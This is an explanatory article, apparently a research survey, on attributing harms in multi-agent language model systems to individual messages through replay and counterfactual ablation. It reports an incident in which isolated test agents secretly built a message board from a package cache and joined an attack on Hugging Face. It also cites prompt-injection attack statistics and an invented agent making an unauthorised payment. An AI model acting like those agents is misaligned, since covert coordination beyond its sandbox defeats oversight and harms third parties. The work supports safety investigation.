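# Attributing the Outcome of a Multi-Agent Language Model System to Particular Messages

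## What it means to attribute an outcome to a message

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. An agent is an LLM running in a loop. It reads its instructions and the history so far, calls a tool (such as a web search, a code interpreter or a payment form), reads the result and decides what to do next. A multi-agent language model system is several agents working on one task. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic similarly defined such a system as agents, or "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", working together, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. People build these systems to write software, search the web and analyse company finances. When a system does harm, or does unexpectedly well, somebody may need to attribute the outcome, which means working out which part of the exchange between the agents produced it.

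*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) counts a system as single-agent when one model instance does all the planning and acting in one loop, even if it criticises its own drafts. Such an agent can see its whole history. In a multi-agent system, each agent sees only part of the history and must fit what it knows into a message before another agent can use it. Kim and colleagues call the resulting loss a coordination tax. But this arrangement also helps attribution, because much of one agent's influence on another passes through text that people can store and read.

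### Messages, runs and traces

A *message* is a piece of text that an agent sends to one or more other agents. It may be a question, a finding, a plan, a block of code or a formal document such as a product specification. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in which one session acts as lead and the others as teammates. Every agent has a mailbox, which is a file on the user's computer, and an agent sends a message by writing an entry in the recipient's file.

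The team also keeps a shared list of tasks. When a teammate completes one, the software unblocks the tasks that depend on it, and another teammate can pick one up without receiving a message. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term implicit communication for this kind of influence, in which an agent learns about the others by watching its surroundings change. An attribution based only on messages will miss it.

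A *run* is one execution of the system on one task, from the first input to the outcome. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a run as a sequence of decision points. At each one, the software assembles a context from the record so far, and a single agent reads it and writes one message. The *trace* is that stored record, which contains the messages, tool results, memory reads and routing decisions (choices about which agent acts next) in order. The *outcome score* is the number somebody gives to the end of the run, such as 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if not.

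### The communication graph

In the *communication graph*, each node is an agent, and a *link* joins two agents if messages pass, or can pass, between them. Some authors give links a direction. In *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how information leaks between agents, a link from one agent to another means that the second sees the first one's output.

A few shapes of communication graph are common. In a chain, each agent hands its output to the next. In a star, every agent communicates with a central orchestrator, which assigns work and collects results. In a complete graph, every agent can write to every other. Kim and colleagues also tested a hybrid, a star whose outer agents have some links among themselves. Other systems use a shared board, where agents post text for the others to read. The agents in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025)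 have no other way to communicate. A board makes the graph harder to draw because a post has no fixed recipient, so an investigator needs to know which agents read it.

The system's structure affects how far a mistake spreads. By one measure from Kim and colleagues, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and a final step only joined their outputs, compared with 4.4-fold when an orchestrator checked the work. This measure is an estimate, based on the text in the traces, of the extra work that errors caused. The effect is much smaller when counting failed tasks, with the multi-agent systems failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

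The graph that the designers drew may also be wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI started a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep fully apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, they made a message board by creating directories in the cache of a software package repository. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it in about five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. An investigator who relied on the intended design would have had no links between agents to examine, so it is safer to establish first which agents actually wrote to which.

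### A constructed example: the unauthorised payment

This example uses an invented system with four agents, called Scout, Archivist, Coordinator and Executor. In one run, Scout and Archivist each tell Coordinator that an order has been approved, but it hasn't. Coordinator tells Executor to pay if it receives the claim from either of them, and Executor pays if and only if Coordinator tells it to. So Coordinator sends the instruction and Executor makes an unauthorised payment, which gives an outcome score of 1.

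The run contains three messages, and the graph has three links: Scout–Coordinator, Archivist–Coordinator and Coordinator–Executor. It is a small star with Coordinator in the middle. Scout and Archivist have no link between them, so neither misled the other. Let *s* be 1 if Scout's claim reaches Coordinator and 0 if it does not, let *a* be the same for Archivist, and let *c* be 1 if Coordinator tells Executor to pay. Then

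*c* = max(*s*, *a*), and outcome score = *c*.

Real agents do not follow rules this strictly. The same message might lead to a payment in nine continuations out of ten. The example leaves out chance to isolate one difficulty, which is that either of the two false claims was enough on its own.

### What can receive the credit

The broadest candidate is an agent, including everything it does in the run. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) work at this level in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, looking for a score that explains each agent's role in producing the output. In the payment run, Scout sends only one message, so the distinction between Scout and its message matters little. In a long run, an agent might send forty messages, some helpful and some ruinous, and a single score for the agent would combine their effects.

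A step is a narrower unit, one action by one agent at one moment. The agent need not send a message, so Executor's payment counts as a step. Much of the work on failures looks for a single decisive step. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines this as the earliest step at which replacing the actual action with an ideal one would have turned the failure into a success. Qi and colleagues observe that most existing methods assume one cause for one effect. The payment example was designed to violate that assumption.

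An outcome can also be attributed to a link between agents, including all the messages sent over it. Engineers already evaluate links when they decide which to remove. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) cites AgentPrune, a method that removes redundant links to reduce the amount of text the models process. A result about a link concerns how the agents are connected and doesn't show which messages on that link affected the outcome.

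The remaining term, "message", can mean two things. The *slot* is the place in the run where Scout writes to Coordinator, whatever Scout sends there. The *content* is the particular words, here "the order has approval". If an investigator deletes Scout's message, Coordinator receives nothing from Scout, and any change in the outcome mixes the effect of having no report with the effect of not having this particular report. To measure the effect of the words, the investigator has to keep the slot filled and change the content, for instance to "I found no approval for this order".

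Chen and colleagues prove a version of this point. Replacing an agent's message with an empty one changes what the later agents read, and the resulting number measures the effect of the agent's presence rather than of the message it sent. The distortion is the same for every message the agent could have sent at that point, so it does not change how those messages rank. But it can differ between decision points, which makes comparisons between, say, Scout's message and Archivist's unreliable, and more re-runs do not reduce it. Deletion is still a reasonable test for a designer who wonders whether Scout should report at all, but not for someone who wants to know what Scout's false statement did, which is a question about the message's content.

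A message's effect can depend on its apparent sender as well as its words. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment in which Kuan-Yen Chen's group moved identical wrong claims between a model's own reasoning and text labelled as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The relabelling alone raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. A test of a message's content therefore has to keep the sender's label fixed.

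Methods that assign credit to single messages are still rare. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found only one method in its pool that does so counterfactually, by Yanjun Chen, Sun and colleagues.

### Making a difference, contributing a share, being answerable

Someone who says that Scout's message led to the payment may mean that without the message, the outcome would have been different or the payment less likely. They may instead mean that the message contributed a share of the outcome and other messages contributed the rest. Or they may mean that someone is accountable for the payment.

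An investigator who tests each message separately gets one difference per message, and those differences need not add up to the outcome. Shares must add up to it, so they need a rule for dividing the outcome, and people can reasonably prefer different rules. Jiang and colleagues found a related gap when they scored agents by how much their material supported the final output. The scores mostly tracked the damage that followed when the experimenters disturbed an agent, but some agents that had supplied little of the content could still do a great deal of damage. This can happen with an agent like Coordinator, which adds no facts about the order but must give an instruction before any payment goes out.

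Neither number is enough to decide who is answerable. The literature on failures often uses the word "responsible" as a technical label. Qi and colleagues define failure attribution as a function that takes the system's configuration, the trace and the user's request, and returns an agent and the time step at which the failure entered. An engineer can use that pair to find where to look in a log. Whether a person or company must answer for the payment also depends on their duties, the law, and facts outside the trace, such as who let Executor pay without a second check.

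### Counterfactuals and interventions

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), which deals with false statements by scientific agents, uses a simple one about whether the agent would have reached the right answer without the false content at a given step.

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one part of a run, such as withholding a message, after which the run continues. Continuing a recorded run from a chosen point, with or without a change, is a *re-run*. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) writes the comparison as

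Δ*U*(*e*) = *U*(τ) − *U*(τ[*e* → ∅]),

where τ is the run as it happened, *e* is one event in it, *U* is the outcome score, and τ[*e* → ∅] is the run continued from that point without *e*. A substitute message can stand where the formula has ∅.

The idea that a cause is something one can manipulate to change its effect is much older than language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories built on this idea and the many difficulties they face. The practical argument for intervening is that reading a trace cannot replace it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp hold that a label from a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurs alongside it, and their own data show how easily the two are confused. In a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the 9,199 successful ones arrived through the responses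 of outside services, but about the same share of all the test cases they could classify, 84.6%, delivered the attack that way. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is no evidence of an effect in either direction.

Jiang and colleagues object to interventions because changing one message changes the text that every later agent reads. Those agents may then respond differently, so the score describes executions that never took place. Chen and colleagues accept this, but they want to measure that downstream divergence, so they hold fixed only what came before the message. Chen and colleagues are right if the claim is that a message made a difference. The objection has more force when the question is whose material ended up in the actual output, because that is a fact about the recorded run.

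### The four choices

*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines an attribution score relative to a query and rejects the idea of a universal importance score. The query includes the weight given to different combinations of agents, which matters mainly when several parties divide the credit. Attributing an outcome to a single message still involves four choices.

Attribution requires choosing first a unit (agent, step, link, slot or content) and then an outcome score. In the payment example the score is 1 for an unauthorised payment, but an accountant might prefer the sum lost, and in a run with several payments that choice could change which message is held responsible. In a medical system that Lu and colleagues audited, some agents improved diagnostic accuracy but worsened the ethics scores, so whether those agents deserve credit or blame depends on the score.

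The third choice is what to compare the message with. The investigator could use silence, a *placebo message* (a neutral text of the same format and length), a corrected message, or another message the agent might well have sent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's list of ways to alter a history includes planting an error where none occurred, which reverses the test to check whether the error can produce the failure. The choice matters, since Lu and colleagues found that different interventions rank agents differently.

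Last, the claim may concern one run or many. Lu and colleagues average over a distribution of tasks, which suits a designer deciding whether to keep an agent. But if Scout were right about 999 orders in 1,000, we would learn little from that average about the order it got wrong. Even a single run involves chance, because agents can respond differently each time the run continues from the same point. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore resamples a step and measures the shift in the distribution of outcomes. On this approach, a message made a difference if it changed the probability of the harm, for example from 0.2 to 0.9.

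A complete claim about the example would be that, in this run, Scout's words raised the probability of an unauthorised payment by *x* compared with a report that no approval was on file. If two investigators leave out any of the four choices, they can report different values of *x* even when they agree on everything that happened.

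## Recording a run so that it can be re-run from any message

To estimate *x*, an investigator has to restore the run to the moment before Scout wrote to Coordinator, insert a different message and let the agents continue, usually many times. Repeating the whole task is a poor substitute, because the agents may do something different long before Scout writes anything. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful multi-agent runs three times each with unchanged settings, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. An investigator who had altered a message before those repeats could easily have blamed the alteration for the failures.

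The remedy is to hold everything before the message fixed. SymTrace, built by Luan and colleagues, restarts the original software and checks each agent's model and tool calls against the record. If a request matches, SymTrace returns the stored reply; if not, it stops. At the chosen point it switches to live models and tools. The word "replay" can refer to either stage. *NovaFabric* (2026) uses it for reconstruction from stored records, and notes that elsewhere it means giving recorded inputs to a live model, whose answers may differ.

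### What to record

1. Before the run, save the task, the program code, the agents' instructions, the starting contents of files and memory, and each agent's model version and settings. Without these there is nothing to restart. A model's name is not enough to fix its version. Luan and colleagues sent every request to "deepseek-v4-flash", but their records do not confirm which company ran the model or which revision answered.

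2. For every message, save the full text, the sender, the recipients and the time. If the text is missing, there is no original to compare a substitute with. If the sender is missing, the investigator can't hold the sender's label fixed, and if the recipients are missing, nobody knows whose input to change. Without the time, a message has no definite place in the run.

3. Save whether and when each recipient read the message. The surest way is to store the complete input to every model call. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) criticises an earlier collection of failure traces for holding the agents' outputs without their inputs, which can leave the cause of a failure ambiguous. In the payment run, suppose that Coordinator never opened Archivist's message. Then Scout's claim was the only one that counted, and withholding it would have prevented the payment.

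4. For every tool call, save the tool's version, the request, the reply and any change the call made elsewhere. Otherwise the re-run has to ask again and may get a different answer. In one re-run by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia's servers rejected a live request as one too many, although they had answered it in the original run.

5. Save what each agent read from memory at the time it read it. The final contents of memory won't do, because agents may have written to it since. Coordinator might find a note saying that the payment was a mistake, and refuse to pay for a reason that did not exist in the original run.

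6. Save the routing decisions and the order of events. A list of which event depended on which does not settle the order when agents work in parallel. If Scout's and Archivist's claims arrived a second apart, Coordinator may have acted between them.

7. Save clock readings, and both the seed and the current position of every random number stream. Such a stream is a sequence of numbers that a program computes from a starting value, the seed, and uses up as it goes. Without the position, a restored run gets different luck. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a strict check that compares a replay with the log event by event and so catches a step that read the clock without recording it.

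8. Store every substitute message as a new entry that points to the one it replaces. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) insists on this because the original branch is still evidence.

### When the trace is the state

Chen and colleagues give a condition for when such a record is good enough. Let the *state* at some point be everything that affects the chances of what happens next. The trace is the state at that point if, for every message *m* that the investigator wants to try there,

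*P*(later messages, outcome | do(*m*), trace so far) = *P*(later messages, outcome | do(*m*), true state).

The "do" means that the investigator inserts *m*, regardless of what the agent would have sent. The condition is that restarting from the recorded prefix and inserting a message gives the same distribution of continuations as restarting from the true state and inserting that message. When this condition holds, an average over re-runs has only sampling error, which shrinks as the number of re-runs grows. C3, Chen and colleagues' method for scoring a message against its alternatives, depends on this condition.

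They sort systems into three cases. In the *recorded* case, the trace contains every relevant variable and the re-run restores them all. Their own agent teams, which solve mathematics problems, are an example because each agent's input consists of the task, earlier messages and fixed templates.

In the *resampled* case, some component is random and the re-run draws it afresh from the same distribution. Suppose the order database fails on one call in twenty, regardless of anything else. The re-runs can let it fail at random again. The average will still be right, but the extra variation means the investigator needs more re-runs.

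The *hidden state* case covers anything that affects the continuation and that the investigator has neither recorded nor resampled. Suppose the bank rejects a second payment for the same order, and the trace has no copy of the bank's ledger. Every re-run would then end without a payment, whatever Scout wrote, so Scout's message would look harmless. Chen and colleagues treat a system as hidden state unless somebody can show that it belongs to another case. That seems the right default, since the trace doesn't show that a variable is missing.

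Some hidden state can be rebuilt by running the recorded commands again. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) did this to restore the working environments of coding agents in fresh containers (isolated copies of a computer's software). In 707 of 708 branches, every command gave the same return code as before. A return code mostly shows whether a command succeeded, so the matches are good evidence that the environments were restored, but they don't prove that every file was the same.

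### Why a model does not repeat itself at temperature 0

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text.

Running a model again on the same prompt often doesn't produce the same output, even at temperature 0. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which one model, given the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

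Rounding can make a model produce different text when it is re-run on the same input. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. That size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user controls. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one is chosen, and all later text builds on that token.

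Thinking Machines Lab also wrote versions of the underlying routines that add in the same order at any batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test, they slowed a job from its normal 26 seconds to 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an alternative system, LLM-42, that applies its checks only to the requests that need them. But whoever runs the server chooses whether to use these methods, and a customer of a hosted model usually can't.

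Fixing the seed does not solve the problem either, because a seed controls the random choice of tokens but not the arithmetic, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports sparse differences across thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's models. Even sparse differences can be enough to make an agent's run diverge. When Gonuguntla branched coding runs at temperature 0 and continued them with the same model, about half the branches departed from the original with one model and over 90% with another. The models differed in size and in how the server stored their numbers, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of size and storage format. *Causal Agent Replay* adds that some leading models may not accept a temperature setting at all.

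Restoring a run from text also introduces small numerical differences, because the server recomputes the intermediate results it stored while the model was writing, and rounds them slightly differently. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured the consequences on school mathematics problems by replacing single tokens at points where the model was nearly undecided. In the main test, after re-feeding, the estimated effect of a token changed sign, or changed to or from zero, in 33.8% of eligible cases. Repeating the measurement from the stored results, without re-feeding, produced such changes in 15.1%. With batch-invariant routines, both figures fell to zero.

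This tests a premise of C3, but Matteson chose tokens that were near ties, so whole messages may well be less fragile. The errors roughly cancelled on average, so an estimate averaged over many continuations is fairly safe, but a list of "decisive" messages picked from four continuations each is much less safe.

### Exact replay and agreement in distribution

Pakhomov and Nijkamp separate two standards for a restored run. Under *exact replay*, a continuation with the same choices and the same chance outcomes is bit-for-bit identical to the reference. Under *agreement in distribution*, single continuations may differ, but each kind occurs as often as it would from the true state. A claim that Scout's words raised the probability of payment from 0.2 to 0.9 needs only agreement in distribution, but a claim that this payment would not have happened without them, with every other chance event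 turning out as it did, needs exact replay. Exact replay may be unavailable for a hosted model. In a very small test at temperature 1, Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of four comparable calls gave the same reply. On a server they controlled, all 34 did.

In their main experiment, a fixed script instead of a language model worked through simulated tool-using tasks, so any divergence had to come from how they restored the run. They chose 24 states, combining six subject areas, two task sizes and two stages of progress, and made the tools fail at random on 5% or 20% of calls. At each state they saved a snapshot, restored identical copies of it in new processes with the same seed as the live run, and compared what happened next.

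| Comparison | States that diverged, 5% failures | States that diverged, 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Restored snapshot against live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Five restored copies against one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Snapshot with random stream position against live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by replaying the prefix against live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Final grade, in any comparison | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

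When Pakhomov and Nijkamp took the snapshot, the live run had already used part of its random stream, but each restored copy started from the beginning of the stream. The copies agreed with one another because they all drew the same random numbers, but these were not the numbers the live run drew next. With unrelated random sequences, the copies would have diverged from the live run in about 45% and 84% of states. They actually diverged in 38% and 83%, so matching the seed barely helped. Restoring the stream's position removed the divergence. A check of the snapshots' contents caught all 45 errors that Pakhomov and Nijkamp planted in saved fields, but it could not have found this fault because the stream's position was not saved.

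The final grader showed no divergence because the script retried each failed call until it worked. An investigator who compared only outcome scores would have judged the restoration perfect, and it was good enough for that script and score. A language model might instead give up after a failure or ask another agent for help. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences change what a model does.

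### The replay certificate and four changes to the history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want every claim of this kind to come with a *replay certificate*, a measured rate of agreement between restored continuations and a reference. The investigator sets the required rate in advance and leaves the history unedited for the test. The reference must be the live run or a separate run rebuilt from the prefix, because agreement among copies proves little. For claims about probabilities, the certificate instead shows that, over repeated runs, restored and live runs match on a named measure within a stated margin. They found no earlier method that reports such a certificate, and their own two measurements don't apply the full standard either.

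With a certified state, the investigator can change what the agents see and nothing else. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four kinds of change:

- *Healed history* corrects an error, so that Scout reports no approval on file.
- A *provenance swap* keeps the words and changes their apparent source, for instance from Scout to a tool.
- *Placebo or synthetic history* uses placebo messages, or idealised text of the same length. In a study they cite, Jiayuan Liu's group replaced 78 of 80 rounds of a repeated game with invented cooperative ones, and one model's rate of cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%.
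- *Counterfactual injection* plants a false approval in a run that had none.

All four ways of changing a message leave the environment as it was, which can create impossible combinations of message and environment. If Scout also wrote the false approval into the order database, correcting only the message gives Coordinator a truthful report and a false record. To measure the full effect of the error, the investigator has to restart from before the database entry or correct both the message and the entry.

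### Checking whether to trust a re-run

- Compare an unedited re-run with the original. Luan and colleagues reproduced the same failure in 80.78% of attempts from a recorded prefix, against 67.97% when they restarted the task. A change in outcome means little until this background rate is known.
- Match the test to the claim. One re-run cannot establish a probability, and matching final scores cannot establish exact replay.
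- Look for inputs outside the trace, such as shared files, clocks and other users' actions. As *Proof of Execution* (2026) points out, a faithful replay is consistent with the record and does not show that the outside world is still the same.
- Find every action with outside effects. Returning a stored "payment succeeded" does not recreate the payment, and a live re-run may pay twice. *ACRFence* (2026) found that restored agents issue different tool calls, which slip past filters for duplicates. Use a simulated service, or reset the real one to its earlier state.
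- Confirm that the same model still exists. If the provider has withdrawn it, as can happen before an inquiry starts (investigators of one incident could not query its main model), the stored prefix remains readable but nobody can produce new continuations from it. A successor is a weak stand-in: when Gonuguntla switched models partway through a run, 61–94% of the later actions changed, compared with 16–67% when the same model continued.

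## Testing one message by withholding or replacing it

Once an investigator can restore the run to the moment before Scout writes, the test itself is short. Counterfactual message ablation has five steps:

1. Hold everything before the message at its recorded values.
2. Choose what goes in the message's place, which may be nothing.
3. Let the agents continue, so that every later message, tool call and action is new.
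4. Do this many times with the replacement, and as many times with the original message put back.
5. Subtract one rate of harm from the other, and give an interval for the difference.

Investigators need to re-run the system with the original message as well as the replacement, because the recorded run is a biased sample, chosen because the harm happened. Suppose Scout's claim leads to a payment in six out of ten continuations, and the replacement does the same. Comparing the replacement's re-runs with only the recorded run, where the payment happened, would suggest that the replacement prevents four payments in ten, when it prevents none.

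Testing every message in a long run takes a lot of computation, so investigators usually start with the ones they suspect caused the outcome. *DoVer* (2025) describes a debugging method that takes a suspected cause from the log as a hypothesis and tests it by changing the run and executing it again.

### Choosing the replacement

| Replacement | What Coordinator receives in Scout's place | Question it answers |
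|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No message | Did it matter that Scout reported at all? |
| Placebo message | "Status noted, work continues" | Did the content matter, beyond the arrival of some message? |
| Same claim, reworded | "Approval for this order is in place" | Was it the claim or this particular wording? |
| Corrected message | "I found no approval for this order" | Did the false claim matter, compared with the truth? |
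| Same words, other sender | The original words, labelled as a database result | Did the apparent source matter? |

Withholding the message is the easiest test to run and the hardest to interpret, since deletion also shifts what every later reader receives, as Chen and colleagues proved. A placebo separates the two parts of the effect. Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong but Useful*, had five agents propose answers to a science or mathematics problem, while another agent, the integrator, read all five and gave the final answer. Let *F* be the integrator's success rate with all five messages, *R* the rate with one removed, and *N* the rate with neutral text of the same word count in its place. Then

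*F* − *R* = (*F* − *N*) + (*N* − *R*).

The first bracket is the effect of the content, and the second is the effect of having some text there. For a group of messages that had wrong answers but had helped the integrator in earlier tests, the total effect was 25.5 percentage points, with 20.0 from the content and 5.5 from the presence of text.

A placebo message can itself change agents' behavior. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play ten-round games, with or without a one-sentence message before each choice. They measured how often an agent switched its choice between rounds. Irrelevant text formatted as the partner's message made switching more likely in all four models, by 0.5 to 10.9 points compared with no message. In Qwen, the same text without that formatting made switching less likely. Since the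 effect can depend on how the placebo is formatted, it is worth trying more than one.

When a message makes a false claim, the most informative replacement is usually a corrected version of it. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both correcting and corrupting messages in chains of two agents. The second agent, the receiver, had its own evidence, such as passages containing the answer. The researchers kept that evidence fixed and reversed the conclusion of the first agent's message, preserving its citations and format. In all 11 combinations of receiver and question set, making a correct conclusion wrong lowered the receiver's accuracy, and correcting a wrong one raised it.

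Across the study, receivers abandoned 297 of the 2,667 answers that they got right without the message. In 77 of the 82 such cases that Gong and colleagues examined, the receiver had adopted the first agent's wrong answer. To check whether a second look at the question was enough to change an answer, they also gave both branches the same number of model calls on a set of database tasks. In that test, one receiver abandoned 17 correct answers with the message and 2 without it.

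A correction should change as little as possible. If the investigator writes "I found no approval, and this supplier looks fraudulent", the test measures the combined effect of two pieces of information, one of which Scout may never have had. *CausalFlow* (2026) automates the correction and the test. A language model proposes several minimal edits to a step, and the software keeps the earlier steps and reruns the later ones. When it can't rerun them, it uses a predicted continuation, which doesn't test the edit's effect.

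If the investigator suspects that an urgent tone caused the damage, rewording the claim can test that narrower question. Gong and colleagues instead kept a message's reasoning intact and changed only its final answer and one sentence stating the conclusion. This had a statistically significant effect in four of nine combinations. The conclusion alone can therefore change an answer, but the reasoning around it seems to strengthen the effect.

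The evidence on sender labels is mixed. Kuan-Yen Chen's group found large effects when they moved claims between a model's own reasoning and outside sources. Lorè and colleagues also found that in Qwen, an agent's own text reduced switching by 13.1 points when it appeared to come from the partner, while the partner's text reduced it by 4.4 points when it appeared to be the agent's own. But Gong and colleagues detected no difference when they relabelled a teammate's message as unverified tool output or removed the label, although one of their two question sets was too small to rule out a difference. Relabelling may matter more when it moves text between the model and someone else than when it replaces one outside source with another.

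### Why the later messages have to be new

An investigator can save money by editing Scout's message and leaving the rest of the transcript unchanged, but this measures only the message's direct effect on the final agent. Any effect the message had through later messages is already in their text, so keeping that text preserves the effect. In the payment run, removing both false claims this way would leave the recorded instruction to pay in place, and Executor would still pay, so the test would hide the effect completely. Measuring only the direct effect is occasionally right, for instance if Executor could also read Scout's claim on a shared board.

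Removing one message from a recorded game can miss much of the effect of communication, as Lorè and colleagues' games show. When the games ran freely, one model, Granite, switched in 91.7% of rounds without messages, and communication lowered that by 73.5 points. The experimenters then took recorded games, kept the history fixed and removed only the current message. In this test, the message appeared to have almost no effect, increasing switching by 0.75 points. The first figure comes from removing every message and the second from removing one, so they don't measure the same change. Still, most of the effect probably came through the accumulated history, which a test on fixed transcripts leaves in place.

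*Causal Agent Replay* points out that redrawing an early step also redraws every later one. An irrelevant early step can then seem important because the decisive later step may turn out differently when it is redrawn. To correct for this, the paper locates the cause at the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero. But the problem arises from comparing the re-runs with the one observed run. If the original message also gets fresh re-runs from the same point, both sets of runs redraw the later steps, and the expected difference between them is due to the message.

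### How much twenty re-runs can show

Suppose that harm follows in 90% of 20 re-runs with the original message and in 50% of 20 with the replacement. The estimated effect is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the usual formula for a 95% interval around such a difference:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

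Here that is 0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.0045 + 0.0125), or about 0.40 ± 0.26. The message very probably raised the chance of harm, but the increase could be from 0.14 to 0.66. At the same rates, narrowing the margin to ±0.10 would take about 131 re-runs in each condition.

Bowyer and colleagues give this formula in order to argue against it. In their simulations it produced intervals that were too narrow for small samples. If harm follows in 20 of 20 re-runs on both sides, the formula gives 0 ± 0, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty remains after 40 re-runs. They recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every probability of harm as equally likely. After *h* harms in *n* re-runs, that probability has a Beta(1 + *h*, 1 + *n* − *h*) distribution. The investigator draws a few thousand values for each side, subtracts them in pairs and reports the middle 95% of the differences. This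 gives about 0.11 to 0.60 for the earlier example. For 20 out of 20 on both sides, it gives about −0.13 to 0.13, so a modest effect is still possible even when the observed results are identical. *Causal Agent Replay* uses the bootstrap for differences, which resamples the observed results, but Bowyer and colleagues found that this also does poorly with little data.

None of these intervals accounts for how the investigator chose the message. Someone who tests forty messages and reports the largest effect will usually overstate it. Yang and colleagues re-tested 73 wrong-answer messages that had seemed helpful, with 20 new repeats each. The new effects averaged only 0.35 of the original estimates, and 34 of the messages passed an individual test. It is safer to use one batch of re-runs to select messages and a second to measure their effects.

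Some effects are large enough to show in a small sample. On one materials problem, the integrator received five proposals, all wrong. One contained a formula that works out to the right answer, 7.00 mm, but gave 1.73 mm as its final answer. In new calls, the integrator answered correctly in 13 of 40 trials with all five proposals, in 0 of 20 without that proposal, and in 19 of 20 without a different wrong one. An investigator therefore can't find the harmful message just by checking which messages are false. Yang and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

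### SwarmSafe-Delta: messages that lead to a violation

Those experiments scored answers to questions or choices in games. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) applied the test to actions that break a rule. In the larger version, two specialists and a coordinator discuss a simulated workplace task, such as a payment or an account change, and the coordinator recommends an action to an executor. The executor chooses one of three scripts: check the prerequisite and then act, act without checking, or do nothing. Zhu ran the chosen script in two copies of the workplace that differed in one fact, such as whether an approval existed. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, determined whether the script violated policy.

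Zhu generated the upstream messages once and froze them. The executor then received the real message, no message (the hidden condition) or a placebo in the same format. Four models (Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 Next and Nemotron 3 Super) each handled 48 pairs of tasks five times, for 960 matched comparisons. On these tasks the executor could already see the safe script in its list, so it did not strictly need the message.

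| Result | Real message | Placebo | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, four-agent teams | 21.4% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Violations, two-agent teams | 31.7% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| Success where acting was allowed, four-agent teams | 96.5% | 65.9% | 55.9% |

In the four-agent teams, the real message raised violations by 16.4 points over the placebo (interval 13.1 to 19.5) and by 20.3 points over no message. But executors without a message also completed far fewer of the tasks they were allowed to do, and some of their apparent safety came from not getting the work done.

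On another 12 pairs of tasks, the executor needed a lookup route that only the message supplied. With the real message, the safe completion rate was 88.7%, 74.2 points higher than with no message, and violations fell from 10.0% to none. When Zhu supplied a wrong route instead, the executor completed the task safely in 1 of 240 attempts. Zhu built this dependence into the tasks, so the result confirms that the test can detect a helpful message but does not show how often messages help in practice.

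The average for the first set of tasks conceals two opposite effects. In a follow-up, Zhu re-ran the executor on 959 of the frozen four-agent messages and sorted them by what they recommended:

| Coordinator's recommendation | Violations with the real message | Violations with neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 218 of 219 | 21 of 219 |
| Check the prerequisite first | 0 of 713 | 39 of 713 |

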